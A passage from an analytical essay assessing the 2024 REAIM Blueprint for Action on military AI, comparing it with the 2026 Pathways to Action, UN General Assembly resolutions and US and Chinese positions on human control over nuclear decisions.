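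The Blueprint added a clause on nuclear weapons, which the Call to Action did not mention. GZERO's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) cited this clause and noted that, according to the White House, China had earlier refused to commit to keeping nuclear decisions under human control.

China made that commitment two months later. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the statement.

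The Lima statement shows that China did not object to the basic principle, at least by November. China may still have objected to the Blueprint's wording, which is considerably broader. The two presidents spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. That could include the software that processes early warnings of an attack or transmits an order to launch.

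China also declined to endorse the 2026 summit's Pathways to Action, which, as RSIS noted, leaves out human control over nuclear decisions. So the Blueprint's nuclear clause was probably not the only obstacle, unless China had a new reason in 2026. A writer for the state-run Beijing Daily, summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, blamed the vagueness of "responsible use" and a framework that could entrench Western dominance. This is a commentator's view of a later document, but it suggests that by 2026 objections in Beijing concerned who was writing the rules as well as their content.

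## Can a voluntary document restrain military AI?

The Blueprint commits its endorsers only to discussing measures such as testing, to cooperating on capacity-building and to continuing the dialogue (REAIM Summit, paragraphs 10, 16 and 20). A government could keep all three commitments without changing anything in its own armed forces.

Suppose an endorsing state buys software that recommends targets and gives it to its troops without testing it. Other governments could fairly accuse the state of ignoring paragraph 9(d), in which it acknowledged the need for safeguards to make AI reliable. But the state would still be meeting its commitment in paragraph 10 as long as its diplomats kept discussing test protocols. Other governments might never find out about the lack of testing, because the Blueprint has no reporting requirement, inspections or deadlines.

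The state could even cite paragraph 12 in its defence, which protects research, development, experimentation and innovation. But that list does not include deployment, so a rule that kept untested software out of combat would be compatible with the paragraph if it did not restrict the listed activities.

### Who would carry it out?

Harjani thinks the Blueprint was a step forward, but, writing for RSIS in January 2025, he argued that it could not advance military AI governance unless countries committed resources to it. The Blueprint contained no guidance on implementation and set up no institution through which countries could organise and pay for the work.

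He suggested that each of the five co-hosts lead a working group on a particular issue. The endorsing states could fund the Global Commission to support these groups, which would give an advisory body a part in implementation. He also wanted to explore making the regional consultations permanent and involving regional organisations, since governments may prefer to pay for a body they can influence. He acknowledged that this would be difficult in Southeast Asia, where the regional organisation, ASEAN, avoids interfering in its members' internal affairs. A legal review of a country's weapons is a highly internal matter.

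Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London who spoke on Rosen's panel in Seoul, was pessimistic for another reason. Rosen's article for the Carnegie Council quotes him as saying that in talks about norms it is easy to pick off "the low-hanging fruit", such as noting concern, but hard to get much further. Harjani believes that states agreed on useful measures but failed to fund them. If Payne is right, funding would help less, because it would go towards carrying out the easy parts.

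### The case for small steps

Persi Paoli's warning against going "too fast, too soon" concerns the participation of military powers as well as the number of endorsements. These powers own much of the technology, so a weak text that keeps them in the talks may do more good than a strict one they ignore. A slow process also gives governments without a policy on military AI time to write one.

The realistic alternative to a voluntary document may be no agreement at all, given Harjani's doubts about a treaty. Campaigners still want binding law, but the Associated Press reported that the CCW conference of November 2026 ended without a firm commitment to it.

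Rosen thinks the experience of drone warfare suggests that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may work better than regulation at keeping forces within ethical limits. Rules of engagement are a military's instructions on when its troops may use force. A treaty affects what a drone crew does only after lawyers and commanders have turned it into instructions and training, so it makes sense to work on those directly.

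Rosen's argument is a good one for national policy, but it supports the Blueprint only if endorsing the document leads governments to write better rules for their own forces. The instruments she has in mind are non-binding between states, but a superior can punish a soldier who disobeys rules of engagement. No one has that authority over a government that disregards the Blueprint.

The slow pace is also a problem. Alexi Drew, a technology policy adviser at the ICRC, pointed out that while people inside the summit accepted a timetable of years, companies just outside were "actively selling the very systems" that need regulation. Seventeen months after the summit, the United States, which had endorsed the Blueprint, went to war with Iran. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets there. The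 Blueprint has no threshold for judging whether that use was responsible.

### The paragraph on nuclear weapons

Defenders can point to paragraph 5, in which the endorsers called for human control over nuclear decisions, as an advance on the 2023 Call to Action. Harjani saw this as a sign of growing consensus about the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already made this promise, in almost the same words, in a 2022 joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of the four nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Blueprint, only Pakistan had not joined that paper.

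In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a stronger version by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, quoted in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it. Harjani and Liu report for RSIS that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, so Pakistan must have abstained.

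None of the four nuclear-armed endorsers supported the resolution. They may still accept the principle and have objected to the resolution's coverage of whole command systems and its link to disarmament. But Assembly resolutions of this kind, like the Blueprint, are not binding, so fear of a legal duty cannot fully explain their votes. They may have accepted paragraph 5 partly because its wording required little of them.

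### Did the next text get firmer?

If small steps work, each document should be firmer than the last. In most respects, the Pathways to Action that REAIM produced in A Coruña in February 2026 is firmer than the Blueprint:

| Subject | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | Encourage the development of procedures | Conduct reviews, consistent with existing obligations |
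| Testing | Discuss the development of protocols | Promote testing and make it part of procurement |
| Records | Personnel should be able to trace outputs | Maintain audit trails and ways to report incidents |
| Decision-support systems | May deserve policy attention | Should support human judgement, not replace it |
| Responsibility within government | National strategies and policies | Encourage the appointment of a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
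| Avoiding escalation | Encourage confidence-building measures | Consider crisis-communication arrangements and explore visits |
| Nuclear weapons | Maintain human control | No provision |

A defence ministry could use much of the right-hand column as a checklist. Pathways also lists training and fatigue among the factors that affect how well a person can supervise software. The talks did get beyond noting concern, so Payne's prediction was too pessimistic about the content.

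Pathways did not strengthen the obligations, however. It never uses the word "commit". States need only "consider" risk assessments, and the document invites them, along with companies and academics, to do everything else on the list. It also received much less support than the Blueprint.

Harjani and Liu found that Pathways includes two of the five core recommendations in the Global Commission's report, *Responsible by Design*: to base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. According to HCSS, the report took 18 months, and the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced it at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025.

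The states left out the Commission's proposals for a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts to spread knowledge. Harjani and Liu think states were wary of paying for new international bodies. That wariness would also make states reluctant to accept the remedies Harjani proposed in 2025.

They attribute the nuclear omission to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals. That explains why Pathways does not recommend a treaty, but not why it lacks even a voluntary clause like the one four of those states had endorsed in Seoul, which was the Blueprint's clearest advance on its predecessor. The organisers may have omitted it to satisfy the Latin American and Caribbean governments that feared the Seoul clause would legitimise nuclear weapons.

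### What happened at the UN

The defenders have better evidence from the UN, where support has been much wider. The General Assembly had not considered military AI before 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Until then, states had discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN, including REAIM.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which South Korea and the Netherlands had proposed. According to the Assembly's voting record, the United States voted for it, as did China, India and Israel, which had declined to endorse the Blueprint. Only Russia and North Korea voted against. In the resolution, states affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General for a report. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe this report in *Artificial intelligence and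 international peace and security* as the first by a Secretary-General on the subject.

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Eight more states voted in favour than in 2024, but 11 more took part, and the share in favour fell from 96% to 94%. The 2024 vote took place on Christmas Eve, when 27 members did not vote.

Informal exchanges set up by Resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare reports that the ideas ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to sharing information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The participants did not agree on any of these ideas, though they largely agreed that more talks would be useful. Russia firmly opposed binding measures.

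Most states wanted those talks held in a new UN process open to every country, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. China supported a new process, while Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus, which would allow Russia to block any result it disliked.

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third Korean-Dutch resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, as Uyen Nguyen reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) on a South Korean government website. The committee had approved the previous year's text with 166 votes.

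An incrementalist would hope to see this sequence of a report, an informal meeting and then a structured dialogue. The process has also brought in governments that never backed REAIM. But so far the states have agreed mainly to keep talking, which does not by itself limit what an army may do with AI.

### The United States changes course

The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 and voted for the first UN resolution on military AI that December. A year later it voted against the second, as did Israel and Burundi, which had also supported the first. The US delegation said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). But the resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting, which the United States stayed away from.

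The United States has also suspended work on its own Political Declaration on military AI, even though the declaration had gained considerable support among like-minded states, according to Just Security. Just after the Seoul summit, Rosen had urged American diplomats to sign up more countries.

Persi Paoli's theory does not explain this reversal very well. The United States had accepted a list of principles and then rejected a meeting to exchange views, so an increasingly demanding text did not drive it away. The administration that took office in January 2025 saw international rules on AI as an obstacle to winning a technological race. Even if a text is cautious enough for current governments to accept, their successors can still abandon the process.

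A treaty would have been harder to abandon than the Blueprint, because a state must formally withdraw from one. But states can still leave treaties. According to the United Nations account of the session, the General Assembly voted on military AI in December 2025 amid reports that several countries intended to leave the convention banning anti-personnel mines.

REAIM has so far survived without American or Chinese support for its latest document. Harjani and Liu did not know in February 2026 whether there would be another summit, but in June Kenya announced that it would host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security suggests that the organisers could make the summit useful by giving poorer countries better access to the companies that develop the technology. They will need a purpose like this if the UN's structured dialogue goes ahead, because many governments already prefer to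 hold these discussions at the UN.

### What did Seoul cause?

The UN resolutions came after the Seoul summit, but that does not mean the Blueprint caused them. One clear trace of the Blueprint appears in Resolution 79/239, where the UN General Assembly wrote that states need safeguards, some of them concerning "human judgment and control over the use of force". Paragraph 9(e) of the Blueprint contains the same phrase, with only a difference in spelling. Harjani also thinks the resolution incorporated key ideas from the summit.

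On the other hand, the same two governments led both efforts and could have taken their preferred wording to the UN without a summit document. The resolution refers to neither REAIM nor the Blueprint. It cites the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement from the same month as the Seoul summit, in which world leaders decided to keep assessing the risks of military AI, so the subject was also reaching the General Assembly by another route. REAIM's years of workshops and diplomacy probably helped prepare governments for the UN talks, but the Blueprint itself may have contributed little more than some of the language.

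The Blueprint's influence on national policy, on which Rosen's argument most depends, is even harder to trace. The best evidence would be a ministry citing the Blueprint as a reason for changing its testing rules or rules of engagement. Similar wording would not be enough, since the US Defense Department, for example, adopted reliability and traceability as principles for its AI in 2020, four years before the Blueprint.

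Pathways suggests that in 2026 the states behind it thought most of this work was still to come. It describes them as "convinced that the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles in the first two documents. Rosen has proposed that governments publish their policies on military AI and declassify their procedures for using it in decisions about force, which would let outsiders see whether anything had changed. Pathways encourages states to share some of this information with one another, but only "where consistent with national security".
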